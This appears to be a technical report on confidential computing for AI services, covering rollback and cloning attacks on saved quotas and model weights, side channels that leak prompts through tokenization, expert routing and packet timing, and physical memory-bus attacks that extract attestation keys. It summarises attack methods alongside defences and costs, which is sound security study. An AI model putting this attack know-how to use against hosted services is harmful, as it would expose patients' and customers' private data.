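Suppose a service allows a customer 1,000 queries and saves the count after each one. The customer has used 990, so 10 remain. The host crashes the CVM, replaces the file that says "990 used" with an older one that says "10 used", and restarts the service. The service finds a correct tag and allows another 990 queries, for a total of 1,980. If the host repeats this whenever the count reaches 990, the total after n restorations is

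1,000 + 980n.

A fork works even with the newest file. If the host starts two CVMs from it, both read "990 used" and each grants the 10 remaining queries. The customer gets 20 queries, and would get 1,000 from a hundred copies.

A monotonic counter, a trusted number that can only increase, stops the rollback. The service raises the counter at each save and stores the new value inside the encrypted file. With the counter at 990, the service rejects an old file marked 10. But both copies in the fork start from a file marked 990, so both pass. Briongos and Soriente (2023) explain in *No Forking Way* that the fork works only if the copies run at the same time, between two updates of the saved state. A copy started after the next update would have to load the new count.

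A counter can catch the fork if each copy asks to move it from 990 to 991 before answering, and stops if the counter is no longer at 990. Only one copy would succeed. Briongos and Soriente attacked a version of BI-SGX, a system for computing on private data, that used a counter without this check. The program raised the counter with one command and read it with another. The host paused one copy between the two commands until the other had also raised the counter. Both then read the same value and attached it to different data.

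### What an old copy can undo in an AI service

The usage limit that might slow distillation of the company's model depends on such a count. If the customer runs the server, as NVIDIA's architecture allows, they may also control the disk that stores the count. Without a freshness guarantee, a dishonest customer could then restore an older count and get more answers than the limit allows.

A privacy budget is also a limit on queries. A service that publishes statistics about patients can add random noise to each answer so that it reveals little about any one person. The service must also cap the number of answers, because averaging n independent answers to the same question shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√n. After 100 restorations in the example above, an attacker could have 99,000 answers instead of 1,000, and averaging them would cut the noise to about a tenth of the intended level.

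Rollback can also undo changes to access permissions and models. If the hospital dismisses a doctor and removes the doctor's account from the service's access list, restoring an older list gives the doctor access again. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) warn in *CVM-Store* that restoring old model weights can bring back a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, after the model company has removed it.

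AI agents depend even more on saved state. Bodea and colleagues designed Omega to store agents' long-term memory and a log of their actions, and they require the log to be fresh as well as confidential and intact. An agent restored to an old copy of its memory might repeat a payment it had already made, and an auditor given an old copy of the log could miss the first payment.

Going back to an earlier version can also be legitimate, for example when a new model fails in service. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, built Rebound, a system that permits this. It checks that the administrator is authorized to order the change, advances the counter and logs the decision, so the return to an earlier version is recorded as a new step in the history. Rebound also protects the list of eligible versions, because an attacker could otherwise present an old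 list that still included a withdrawn version. It added less than a second to simple software builds and less than 5 percent to the build time of complex ones.

### A crash between two updates

The counter and the file are stored in different places, so the service can't update both at once. If it raises the counter to 991 and loses power before saving the new file, the newest file still contains 990. The service will then reject every file it has and never start again.

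If the service saves the file first, a crash can leave a file marked 991 and a counter at 990, so the service must accept files one step ahead of the counter. The host can exploit this by submitting a request, looking at the answer, cutting the power before the counter moves, and restarting from 990 with a different request. Withholding the answer until the counter has moved helps, but Parno and colleagues warn that the processing time or output size may already reveal the answer.

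Memoir solves this by storing a hash of the whole sequence of requests instead of their number. If rₙ is the nth request and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the stored value is

Hₙ = Hash(Hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ).

The host saves the current state and the next request to disk. The protected program then updates the hash in a small trusted memory before carrying out the request. If the machine crashes during request 991, the host supplies the state after request 990 together with request 991. The program checks that they produce the stored hash and runs request 991 again. It refuses any other request because the hash would differ.

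Repeating the request is safe because Memoir requires deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same state and input. Even the random noise in a privacy service comes from a saved seed, so an attacker who repeats a query gets the same noise and can't average it out.

Updating the hash first also prevents a timing attack. Suppose a password checker takes longer when a guess is wrong. If the hash were updated only after the check, an attacker could cut the power as soon as the delay revealed a failure, and the failed guess would not be counted.

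Memoir kept the hash in a TPM and added 76 milliseconds to each request. The TPM's permanent memory tolerated only about 100,000 writes, so one write per second would wear it out in 28 hours. A faster variant writes to it only twice per boot but needs a backup power supply. Memoir also doesn't support multithreaded programs such as language model servers. The model company could still use Memoir for a small separate program that keeps the quota or the access list.

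### Asking other machines for the newest version

In *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017), several SGX processors keep counters for one another. According to the paper, an attacker must reset every participating machine to its initial state to violate integrity. Briongos and Soriente note that the host could instead fork the group during setup, so ROTE relies on a trusted administrator at that stage.

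*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) uses small programs called endorsers, each in its own TEE. An application records a hash of its state in a ledger, a list that only grows, and each endorser keeps the latest entry in memory. Endorsers have no command for reverting to an earlier entry. When the application requests the latest entry, the endorsers sign it together with the application's nonce. Each write also specifies its position in the ledger, so if two forked copies both try to write entry 991, only one succeeds.

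Nimble accepts a reply once a majority of endorsers has signed it. With n endorsers, a majority is q = ⌊n/2⌋ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Any two majorities share at least 2q − n members, so with three endorsers, q is 2 and any two majorities share at least one endorser. Suppose endorsers A and B have signed "991 used", while C was offline and still holds "990 used". To pass off 990 as current, the host needs two signatures, but only C will sign it. With four endorsers, three must sign, so the service still survives only one failure, whereas with five it survives two.

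The host can restart A and B, which erases their memory and signing keys. It still can't roll back the ledger, because replacement endorsers cannot sign with the old keys, but the service stops. Angel and colleagues acknowledge that losing a majority of endorsers means giving up either availability or the guarantee against rollback. Nimble therefore replaces endorsers while a majority still works. The old ones sign their final state and erase their keys before the new ones take over.

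This arithmetic assumes that no endorser's TEE is compromised. Angel and colleagues exclude physical attacks, and an operator who could extract the keys of two out of three endorsers could sign any history. Nimble's trusted code is fairly easy to check because it has only about 2,300 lines, compared with 55,500 for CCF, Microsoft's ledger system. Angel and colleagues also proved Nimble's core protocol safe. Applications need changes to use Nimble, and adapting the Hadoop file system took three person-months.

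The service's users can also help detect rollback. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which clients keep a short record of the history they have seen. If a doctor's record includes query 991 and the server's history ends at 990, the doctor's software can detect the rollback. Two doctors on different forks would notice only when their records were compared. The method suits colleagues who trust one another but not the enforcement of a usage limit, because the customer who would have to report the rollback gains extra queries from it.

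### Newer designs and their costs

An application that only detects a rollback must stop, so the attack still causes an outage. Chu and colleagues aim for resistance, which means recovering the lost data and continuing to run. Their system, Rollbaccine, copies disk writes to backup machines and restores them after an attack. It works beneath the file system, so applications need no changes. To save time, it waits for the backup only when the application has marked a write as one that must survive a crash.

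Sommer and colleagues' CVM-Store groups writes into epochs and updates an external counter once per epoch. A crash can undo the epoch in progress, or up to two epochs in a faster mode. If a service answered 1,000 queries a second and updated the counter every 100 milliseconds, each crash could erase about 100 queries from the count. A quota service would therefore have to update the counter before each answer. Model weights rarely change, so the delay hardly matters for them. CVM-Store saved a 105-gigabyte training checkpoint as fast as an ordinary Linux file system.

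The costs below come from different machines and tests, so they support only rough comparisons. Sommer and colleagues report the figures for SGX counters.

| Defence | What keeps the newest version | What the user must trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX counters | Hardware counter | The processor's maker | 60–250 ms per update; wear out within days |
| Memoir | TPM | The TPM and the layer that isolates the program | 76 ms per request |
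| ROTE | Group of SGX machines | The processors and a setup administrator | Less than local permanent memory |
| Collective memory | Clients | The other clients | A record on each client |
| Nimble | Majority of endorsers | The endorsers' TEEs | Under 3.2 ms with storage in memory; typically 30–40 ms per write with replicated storage |
| Rollbaccine | Backup disks | The TEEs | Up to 19% in most tests; 71% of throughput in the worst |
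| CVM-Store | External counter | The counter service | About 1% for large writes; 1–19% for large reads |

Rollbaccine was 208 times faster than Nimble on write-heavy work, so there is good reason to prefer it for a busy database. Nimble is a better fit for a small record that changes only a few times a second, such as an access list. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) shows that a group of replicas can also recover from rollback without trusted counters or permanent storage.

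Other defences address cloning. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) uses leases to control how many copies of a program may run. Briongos and Soriente's CloneBuster lets SGX enclaves detect copies of themselves on the same machine. Each enclave repeatedly fills chosen parts of the processor's cache and checks whether another copy has displaced its data. CloneBuster slowed applications by at most 4 percent and needs no outside service, but it can't detect copies on other servers.

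### Applications open to cloning

Briongos and Soriente examined 72 SGX applications and found 14 that an attacker could fork by cloning. Three of these already used monotonic counters against rollback. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same 72 applications more fully. Databases were affected most, with 9 of 14 vulnerable. Six of the 72 applications were vulnerable to rollback.

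The sample came from public lists of SGX projects, many of them research prototypes, and the team judged most of the projects from papers and code without running an attack. The 14 cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how many commercial services are vulnerable, but they show that developers who had thought about rollback could still overlook cloning.

SGX makes cloning easy because enclaves with the same code on the same machine get the same storage key. Similarly, in the hospital's case, the model company's key service sends the same weight key to every CVM that passes attestation. The company needs this to run several servers, but those servers then have to share any quota.

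### What current platforms provide

Early versions of SGX had trusted counters, but TDX and SEV don't, as Burke and colleagues note. AMD advertises rollback protection for SEV-SNP, but it covers the security processor's firmware, not a customer's files. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software attack that defeats this protection on first-generation SEV-SNP processors.

Chu and colleagues report that Google's Confidential Space, Azure's Confidential Containers and Amazon's Bottlerocket check disks for modification. This works well for a system image that never changes, because attestation can cover its hash, but a database has no fixed hash. Signal, the messaging service, therefore built its own rollback protection for its key-recovery system. Without it, an attacker could guess a user's PIN, restore an earlier count of failed attempts and guess again.

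The model company needs a similar addition if its service keeps a quota or an access list. A counter in a virtual TPM that the operator runs outside the CVM would not help, because the operator could reset it. The company's key service is a better place for the counter if it runs outside the operator's control. CVM-Store follows this pattern. Each restarted CVM must pass attestation again before it receives its storage key, and the counter service rejects cloned or restored copies.

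The hospital's summariser can avoid most rollback and forking problems by being stateless. If it loads a fixed image and fixed weights, answers each request and keeps nothing, there is no saved state to roll back, and running two copies only duplicates work. Briongos and colleagues judged that cloning did not apply to any of the seven machine-learning systems in their sample.

Even a stateless service must load the right weights. Last month's file would still pass an authenticity check, so the image should contain the hash of the current version, or the company should encrypt each version under a separate key and stop releasing the old keys. With separate keys, the key service's list of approved versions is saved state that needs protection. The hospital's login system can limit dismissed doctors' access by issuing permissions that expire within minutes, but the CVM then needs a reliable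 clock, which it can't get from the host.

Keeping nothing on disk does not protect an application from cloning if its users share data in memory. Seven of the 14 vulnerable applications saved no state that an attacker could usefully restore, so rollback did not affect them, but cloning did. Five were databases that kept essential records in memory, and users of different clones could see different versions of the same data. The other two were proxies, which forward requests from many users so that nobody can tell who sent each one. A host that gives each user a separate copy of such a proxy can link requests to users, even though every copy passes attestation.

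## What AI computation leaks through timing and memory access

The host can learn about the hospital's notes just by observing the CVM. It assigns the CVM's memory, schedules its processor time and forwards its packets, so it can record which parts of memory the server uses, how long each step takes and how much data leaves. Vendors exclude most of these side channels from their security guarantees, so how much leaks depends largely on the software inside the CVM.

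### Measuring a leak in bits

Suppose a program processes an input x with weights w. Everything an attacker can observe during the run forms a trace, O(x, w), which may include memory addresses, times and packet sizes. A program is data-oblivious if the trace is the same for all secrets of a given public size:

O(x, w) = O(x′, w′) whenever x and x′ have the same size, and so do w and w′.

A program that uses random numbers produces a different trace each time, so it needs a looser definition, which requires that no attacker with realistic computing power can tell one secret's traces from another's.

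A program with N possible traces reveals at most log₂ N bits per run. A data-oblivious program without randomness has one trace, so it reveals 0 bits. A program that takes a fast path for some notes and a slow path for others has two traces, so it reveals at most 1 bit. Even that one bit can be serious if the slow path is for notes that mention HIV.

Size is public in this definition, although it can reveal a lot. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this using 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. An attacker who has the whole list needs about 14.3 bits of information to identify one prompt. Length in bytes provided 8.75 of those bits, leaving as much uncertainty as a choice among 46 equally likely prompts. No attacker has a list of the hospital's notes, so length would reveal less about their wording, but it could still distinguish a brief discharge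 letter from a long medical history.

### Which steps depend on the text

Most of a language model's arithmetic is dense matrix multiplication, which processes every entry in a fixed order. The memory addresses it uses depend on the matrices' sizes, not their values. The risk of leaking data comes from steps that look up values or skip unnecessary work.

| Step | What depends on the text | Where it usually runs |
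|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | Table entries read while splitting text into tokens | Processor |
| Embedding lookup | Row of numbers read for each token | GPU |
| Dense matrix products | Nothing, for a given length | GPU |
| Expert routing | Parts of the model that process each token | GPU |
| Prefix caching | Whether the server can reuse earlier work | GPU, managed by the processor |
| Speculative decoding | How many tokens the server produces at once | GPU |
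| Detokenization | Table entries read while turning tokens back into text | Processor |
| Sending the answer | Number of tokens and their lengths | Processor and network |

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Predictable text passes the check more often, so it comes out faster.

Further optimisations can make the matrix products leak too. *SparSEEty* (2026) presents an attack that extracts tokens from servers that exploit sparsity by skipping calculations that hardly affect the result. The weights can leak as well. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovers weights from partial memory traces by exploiting the simple functions that a network applies between matrix products.

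### How much expert routing could reveal

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If each layer has 8 experts and the router picks 2, there are 28 possible choices, so the choice reveals at most log₂ 28 ≈ 4.8 bits per token in each layer. Over 32 layers the limit is about 154 bits, while identifying one of 32,000 tokens takes about 15 bits.

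The 154 bits are an upper bound, and they leak only if the attacker can see the routing choices. Choices in different layers are correlated, so later layers partly repeat what earlier ones revealed. The calculation therefore doesn't show whether routing identifies the token.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested how much routing choices reveal about text in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which picks 4 of 32 experts for each token in each of 24 layers. These choices can carry at most about 363 bits per token. Using real text, they estimated the information in each layer and got a total of 206 bits per token, which is still an upper limit because it ignores the overlap between layers. They then trained a second model to reconstruct text from the routing choices, and it recovered 91.2 percent of tokens in 32-token passages.

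Nuriyev and Kulp recorded the choices directly from the model, so their result shows what an attacker could do with a complete trace but not how to get one. They did not test long passages, measure accuracy with only some of the layers, or try the decoder on a different model. Random errors in the trace made the decoder less accurate but did not prevent it from recovering text.

*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) obtained routing information through side channels. While a model reads a prompt, it groups the tokens by expert, so an observer sees only how many tokens each expert received. The model writes its answer one token at a time, so the observer can see which experts handled each token. The paper reports success rates of 99.8 percent at inferring private inputs in healthcare records and 92.8 percent at reconstructing answers.

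The attacker needed to share a software library with the victim. On a CPU, it also needed to share a core, and on a GPU, it needed to read the performance counters. The full attack was demonstrated on a workstation with an NVIDIA RTX A6000, not on a confidential GPU. The hospital's CVM has its own private copy of each library, so this attack would not work there unchanged.

### What the CPU host can see

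*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) provides the best evidence about a hostile host. Its attacker controls the hypervisor of an Intel TDX server but has no physical access and no help from the guest. TDX lets the host temporarily block a page of the guest's memory, a function intended for memory management and migration. When the guest next needs that page, the processor notifies the host. The host then uses timing differences in the shared cache to narrow the access down to a 64-byte line, without reading the memory's contents.

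These addresses are useful to an attacker because the tokenizer's lookup table usually stays in the same place until the program restarts, and the vocabularies of most models are public. The attacker must first find where the entries are, which took about six hours for Llama 3.2. After that, recording a single run is enough to recover a prompt.

Hornetz and colleagues tested 500 one-sentence questions on small versions of two models in the llama.cpp inference program. They scored each result by how many characters would have to change to match the original.

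| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the prompt | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Prompts recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Social Security numbers recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Complete credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

The last two rows come from a separate test with 500 invented personal profiles. For the questions, another language model picked the prompt out of the recovered fragments. Tokenization took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma while the attacker observed it, so a user would hardly notice the attack.

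The test guest had one CPU core and ran the model on the CPU, unlike the hospital's server. Using a GPU would not prevent the attack, because tokenization usually runs on the CPU. A server handling many notes at once would probably produce a trace that is harder to interpret, but this gives little protection to a hospital that sends one note at night.

Detokenization, which converts a model's answer from tokens to text, uses similar tables. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Mirsky and colleagues (2026) recovered the output of locally run models from cache activity during this step. *I Know What You Said* (2025) instead exploits the embedding lookup, recovering the tokens from cache accesses and their order from timing. *Spill The Beans* (2025) also recovers tokens from the processor's cache. Embedding attacks are less of a threat to the hospital because its embedding table is in GPU memory.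 Lee and colleagues assume that the host cannot observe accesses there when the GPU is in confidential mode.

That assumption covers memory accesses inside one GPU. Nuriyev and Kulp point out that if a model's experts are spread over several GPUs, an attacker might only need to detect which GPU is active. Neither they nor Ding and colleagues tested whether the host of a confidential eight-GPU server can do this.

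### When fixed addresses were not enough

A program can use the same memory addresses every time and still leak information. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with an attack on neural networks protected by AMD SEV. SEV's memory encryption is deterministic, so a host that could read the ciphertext could see when a write to an address repeated an earlier value. In a matrix product, those repetitions depend partly on the weights.

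The repetitions revealed too little to calculate each weight, so Yuan and colleagues trained a network to produce weights that would do the same job as the hidden ones. For two-way classification, the network needed a trace of only one run, and the attacker did not have to query the model or know its structure. The resulting models reached 77 to 97 percent accuracy.

These were classification and regression models for data such as photographs and chest X-rays. A copy that classifies images correctly is much simpler than a copy of a large language model, so the result does not show that a host could steal the model company's weights this way. Intel's TDX and AMD's newer Ciphertext Hiding also stop the host from reading the ciphertext. The attack still matters for the formal definition because O(x, w) must include everything the attacker can see. Code that was oblivious when the trace contained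 only addresses was no longer oblivious once the trace included ciphertext.

### What a GPU co-tenant and other users can see

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one GPU into partitions that are supposed to isolate co-tenants, the customers whose programs share the GPU. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that partitions of the GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU, share a driver and the counters used to decide when to move data into GPU memory. By timing its own data transfers, a program in one partition could identify the language model running in another with about 90 percent accuracy or better, and estimate the number of tokens that model processed to within 4.6 on average.

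NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider the leak a security issue, because the leak was coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. They answer that the attack doesn't require a shared NVLink connection. NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, since it reveals nothing about a prompt's wording. The hospital can avoid it anyway, because NVIDIA's supported configurations for confidential containers give all of a server's GPUs to one CVM.

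Other users of the same AI service can also use response times to work out someone's prompt, without access to the hardware. Many prompts begin with the same text, so inference servers keep the KV cache for earlier beginnings and reuse it, which produces the first token sooner when a new prompt matches. An attacker can submit guesses, time the responses and extend each correct guess. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports that three such attacks reached success rates of up to 100 percent on unprotected servers, with wide variation between set-ups. A TEE does not prevent these attacks, because the attacker is an ordinary customer timing their own requests.

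An attacker can sometimes recover another user's prompt just by submitting prompts that are processed in the same batch. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a design in which each expert chooses tokens from all the prompts in a batch, so one user's tokens can affect how the model handles another's. The attack extracted a complete prompt from a two-layer test model, using an average of 100 queries per token.

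### What a network observer can see

An internet provider or someone on the hospital's network sees only encrypted packets, and so does the host. But the usual encryption for web traffic preserves length:

size of ciphertext = size of plaintext + a constant.

If a service streams its answer token by token, the packets show roughly how long each token is and when the model produced it. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, trained classifiers on these patterns for 28 commercial models to pick out questions about whether money laundering is legal from up to 11,716 unrelated questions. The best classifier for each model scored between 71.2 and 100 percent, where 100 percent is perfect.

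McDonald and Bar Or also considered a case where only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find a fifth of those conversations without any false alarms. The sample is too small to support that projection. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on 11,716 questions, its true error rate could be about 1 in 4,000. It would then raise two or three false alarms for every target conversation, so most of its alarms would be false. The evidence that topics leak is much stronger than the evidence that someone could monitor a whole population this way.

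A hospital is an easier target in one respect, because the observer already knows its traffic is medical and has fewer topics to distinguish. McDonald and Bar Or also describe earlier attacks that reconstructed answers from token lengths or inferred a translation's language from the total number of tokens.

### What the defences cost

Constant-time code can remove a leak completely if the programmer can replace each secret-dependent branch or address with a fixed one. This is difficult for a tokenizer, which repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces of text, with each step depending on the result of the last. Lee and colleagues tried moving tokenization entirely to the GPU, where the host could not observe it, but it ran 632 times slower.

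Oblivious RAM (ORAM) instead keeps the lookups but hides which entry each one reads. OTRO uses a version that stores the table in a secret random order. The program copies each entry it reads into a small private list and scans that whole list at every lookup. If the list already contains the entry, the program reads an unused dummy entry from the table instead. The host sees one new, random-looking address each time. After a fixed number of lookups, the program must reshuffle the table.

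Shuffling is slow, but a tokenizer's tables never change, so OTRO keeps several shuffled copies and reshuffles the used ones in the background while the GPU works on an earlier part of the prompt. Lee and colleagues prove that an attacker cannot feasibly distinguish the memory traces of any two runs with the same number of lookups. In their ShareGPT test, the number of lookups leaked 3.94 bits beyond the prompt's length. Rounding that number up with dummy lookups cut the leak to 0.01 bits.

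| Defence | Reported cost | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer with tree-based ORAM | 3.1 times the wait for the first token, on average | Length, processing time |
| OTRO | About twice the wait at 2,000 words, none at 100,000, for three of four models; 1.2–2.4 GB of memory | Length, processing time |
| Random padding of packets | Extra traffic | Topic; classifier score falls from 97.5% to 92.9% |
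| Sending five tokens at a time | Less smooth streaming | Topic; score falls from 98.2% to 94.8% |
| Injecting fake packets | Two to three times the traffic | Topic; score falls from 98.1% to 93.3% |
| Separate prefix cache for each user | Loss of all savings from shared beginnings | Repetition in a user's own prompts |
| Separation only after the shared beginning | An estimated 7% of the caching benefit | Whether the shared beginning is in the cache |

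The traffic scores are for versions of GPT-4o mini, for which these defences worked less well than for most models. Sending five tokens at a time worked much better for several others. The hospital has a simpler option, because a summary doesn't have to appear word by word. The server can wait until the summary is complete, pad it to one of a few standard lengths and send it all at once. An observer would then learn the approximate length and the total time.

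Hornetz and colleagues also tested an oblivious table and found lookups 53 to 369 times slower. They consider this acceptable for short prompts because each lookup still takes only microseconds, but Lee and colleagues call it impractical. OTRO should be fast enough for most patient notes, since the first token arrived after about a quarter of a second at 2,000 words. The exception was the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, whose GPU work finished too quickly to hide the time spent shuffling.

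For prefix caches, *Mirage* (2026) calls complete separation the most direct defence and notes that systems which separate only sensitive text still have to recompute whatever they mark as sensitive. Addagada's design mixes a secret value for each user into the labels of cached blocks from the point where prompts start to differ, so users can share the standard instructions at the beginning but their requests can never match after that. *Isonomy* (2026) isolates every request, at nearly the throughput of full sharing. If each hospital has its own CVM, other hospitals already cannot access its cache, and separation by user then protects one doctor's prompts from another's guesses.

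### Is constant-time code realistic advice?

In its April 2026 response to TDXRay, Intel said developers can mitigate this type of attack in software inside the TEE by following Intel's side-channel guidance. AMD also leaves mitigation to developers and recommends constant-time code.

The vendors' advice works well for encryption. Hornetz and colleagues recovered a key from a version of the AES cipher that uses lookup tables, but developers have long had versions without them. OTRO shows that software can protect a tokenizer too, but following the advice for this one component took a research project. Lee and colleagues describe OTRO as the first oblivious tokenizer to match the speed of an ordinary one on long prompts, and it appeared two months after Intel's reply. It is still not fully constant-time, because it contains a comparison whose branch depends on the secret, and its proof doesn't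 cover instruction timing.

Other parts of an inference server save time by treating inputs differently. A constant-time mixture-of-experts layer would have to run every expert for every token. Running 8 experts instead of 2 takes four times the expert computation. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which Ding and colleagues attacked, uses 6 of its 64 experts and would need more than ten times as much. A constant-time server would also have to give up prefix caching and speculative decoding, and make every answer the same length. Commercial services are unlikely to accept all of these changes.

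Hardware changes would help every program. Hornetz and colleagues propose letting a guest refuse the page-blocking function, which many CVMs do not need because they never migrate, but TDX has no such setting. They also suggest changing the cache so that the host's timing tests no longer affect the guest's data. Until the hardware changes, a guest can watch its own performance counters for unusually many page faults and cache misses, though this detects an attack only after it has started.

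Some users trust the operator. When T-Time, a timing attack on TDX, appeared in October 2025, Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* concluded that the company's TEE products were not directly affected because they ran on cloud providers that the company trusted not to misuse the hypervisor. This is a reasonable business decision, but it gives up the protection from the operator that the hospital wanted.

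The model company can do more than the hospital to limit these leaks. It can install an oblivious tokenizer and detokenizer, keep the embedding table and experts on the confidential GPU, separate users' caches and send complete, padded answers. Running the whole model on the processor would leak more, because the host could also watch the embedding lookups and expert routing. It would also be slow. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model took 11 seconds per request on a processor and 0.4 seconds on a confidential GPU. The hospital should ask for these measures by name, because an attestation report identifies the software but does not limit what the software's timing and memory accesses reveal.

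## Physical access to the server

Every leak described so far needs only software, and a careful model company can close many of them. It has much less defence against someone who opens the server and puts a device between the processor and its memory. Critics of confidential computing build an argument about the operator on this:

1. Confidential computing treats the operator as an attacker.
2. The operator holds the machine.
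3. Whoever holds a machine can attach devices to it.
4. A guarantee that excludes such devices therefore does not hold against the operator.

Schneier on Security takes this position. A reader, Rob Stubbs, replied there that the main benefits of TEEs are protection from malicious code on the same machine and proof of what is running. He thought that resisting every physical threat would take the anti-tamper mechanisms of a hardware security module, a sealed device for storing keys. Stubbs thus accepts the conclusion and gives up the claim that TEEs protect against whoever holds the machine. How large a concession this is depends on who "the operator" is.

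### Who holds the machine

A remote intruder who takes over the hypervisor controls the host but has no physical access to the server. Confidential computing protects best against this kind of attacker, although software alone sometimes achieves what a physical attack would. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents an attack that misdirects the memory traffic of AMD's security processor during startup. This leaves the page-ownership table uninitialised, so a malicious hypervisor can read and change a guest's memory or forge attestation reports. AMD's exclusion of physical attacks does not cover this attack, which needs only a malicious host.

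*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that requires control of the hypervisor and boot firmware, plus one brief visit to the server. After that visit, the attack runs entirely in software. A technician who replaces faulty memory modules may have no administrator account, and an administrator may never enter the building. If the operator separates these jobs, the attacker must recruit a second person or find a software flaw.

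The company can give both jobs to the same person, so all the premises hold when the attacker is the company or a state that compels it to cooperate. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering during delivery as a risk, in which case the person who plants the device does not work for the operator.

### How encrypted memory gives away its contents

Server processors encrypt memory deterministically. If m is a 16-byte block of data, a its address and k the key, memory holds

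c = E(k, a, m),

so equal data at one address give equal ciphertexts.

Suppose a program writes each patient's test result to one address, as 0 for negative or 1 for positive, and nothing else in the block changes. For five patients, someone watching the memory bus might see these ciphertexts, shortened here to two characters:

7F, C2, 7F, 7F, C2.

The watcher cannot decrypt the test results but can tell that patients 2 and 5 had the same result. If the watcher is patient 2 and tested positive, they learn that patient 5 did too.

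Cryptographic keys are easier to read this way than free text, because each block of text can hold a vast number of values. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked a signing program that first fills a small table with multiples of a public value, then selects entries according to successive pieces of a secret number. The attacker knows what the table contains and can therefore label its ciphertexts. If each piece were 4 bits long, the table would have 16 entries, and recognising 64 selections would reveal a 256-bit secret number, from which the attacker could compute the private key. The researchers extracted an Intel attestation key by observing a single signature.

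Constant-time code does not prevent this, because the ciphertext reveals the value itself even when the program's timing and addresses are regular. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time code inside an SEV-SNP guest. The guest ran on a Zen 5 processor with AMD's Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext but does not stop an attacker from reading it on the bus.

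The encryption also lacks freshness, so an attacker can roll memory back to an earlier state. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare it to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If an attacker discards the write that changes a result from 0 to 1, the old ciphertext stays in memory and decrypts correctly to 0. The attacker can do this without having the key or reading any data.

### What the attacks achieved

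Researchers published three attacks with interposers in autumn 2025, and DDRop followed a year later.

| Attack | Memory | Type | Equipment cost | Platforms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Passive | About $1,000 | SGX | Extracted an attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Active | $50 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Read SGX memory; broke SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Passive | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Extracted an Intel attestation key and a guest's signing keys |
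| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Active | $159 in parts | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Read a TDX guest's memory; forged a TDX launch measurement |

A passive device only observes memory traffic, while an active one changes what reaches the memory. These devices cost far less than the roughly $170,000 that Chuang and colleagues cite from earlier work. DDRop's $159 cost excludes research and assembly labour, but its designers have published the plans and firmware, so the next attacker can skip much of the research.

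Newer servers are not safer. According to Intel, WireTap and Battering RAM affect only third-generation Xeon processors, but TEE.fail affects the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6. The processors affected by TEE.fail include both Intel generations that NVIDIA lists for confidential containers. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that Intel responded to Battering RAM by pointing to its multi-key memory encryption as additional protection. TDX already uses that encryption, and TEE.fail and DDRop both broke TDX.

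Startup checks don't reliably detect an active device. The Battering RAM team told The Hacker News (2025) that its device turns malicious only after startup, when a switch is flipped. The passive DDR5 attack had to slow the memory bus, which an operator might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed.

DDRop gives an attacker control of a TDX server by discarding writes to memory. When the TDX module creates a page table, it fills the table with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the table keeps data the attacker left there earlier, and the attacker's own CVM can then reach any physical address. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access to switch a victim's CVM into debug mode and copy its memory. Each attempt to switch the mode had a 50 percent chance of success, because the altered setting decrypts to random data. They then restored the original data, and the victim's attestation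 report showed nothing unusual.

Intel's stronger memory mode, Cryptographic Integrity, would keep the attacker from tampering with a CVM that uses a different key. But the attacker could still forge the launch measurement of their own CVM, because it uses their own key. A CVM with a back door could then pass as the model company's approved server, receive the weight key and collect the hospital's notes.

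### What a stolen key can do elsewhere

SGX and TDX attestation both depend on one Intel-signed enclave on each machine. The enclave uses a certification key, certified by Intel, to approve the keys that sign attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted this certification key from a machine that Intel's service rated fully up to date. They could then approve their own signing keys and produce valid reports for programs that ran outside any TEE, on any processor.

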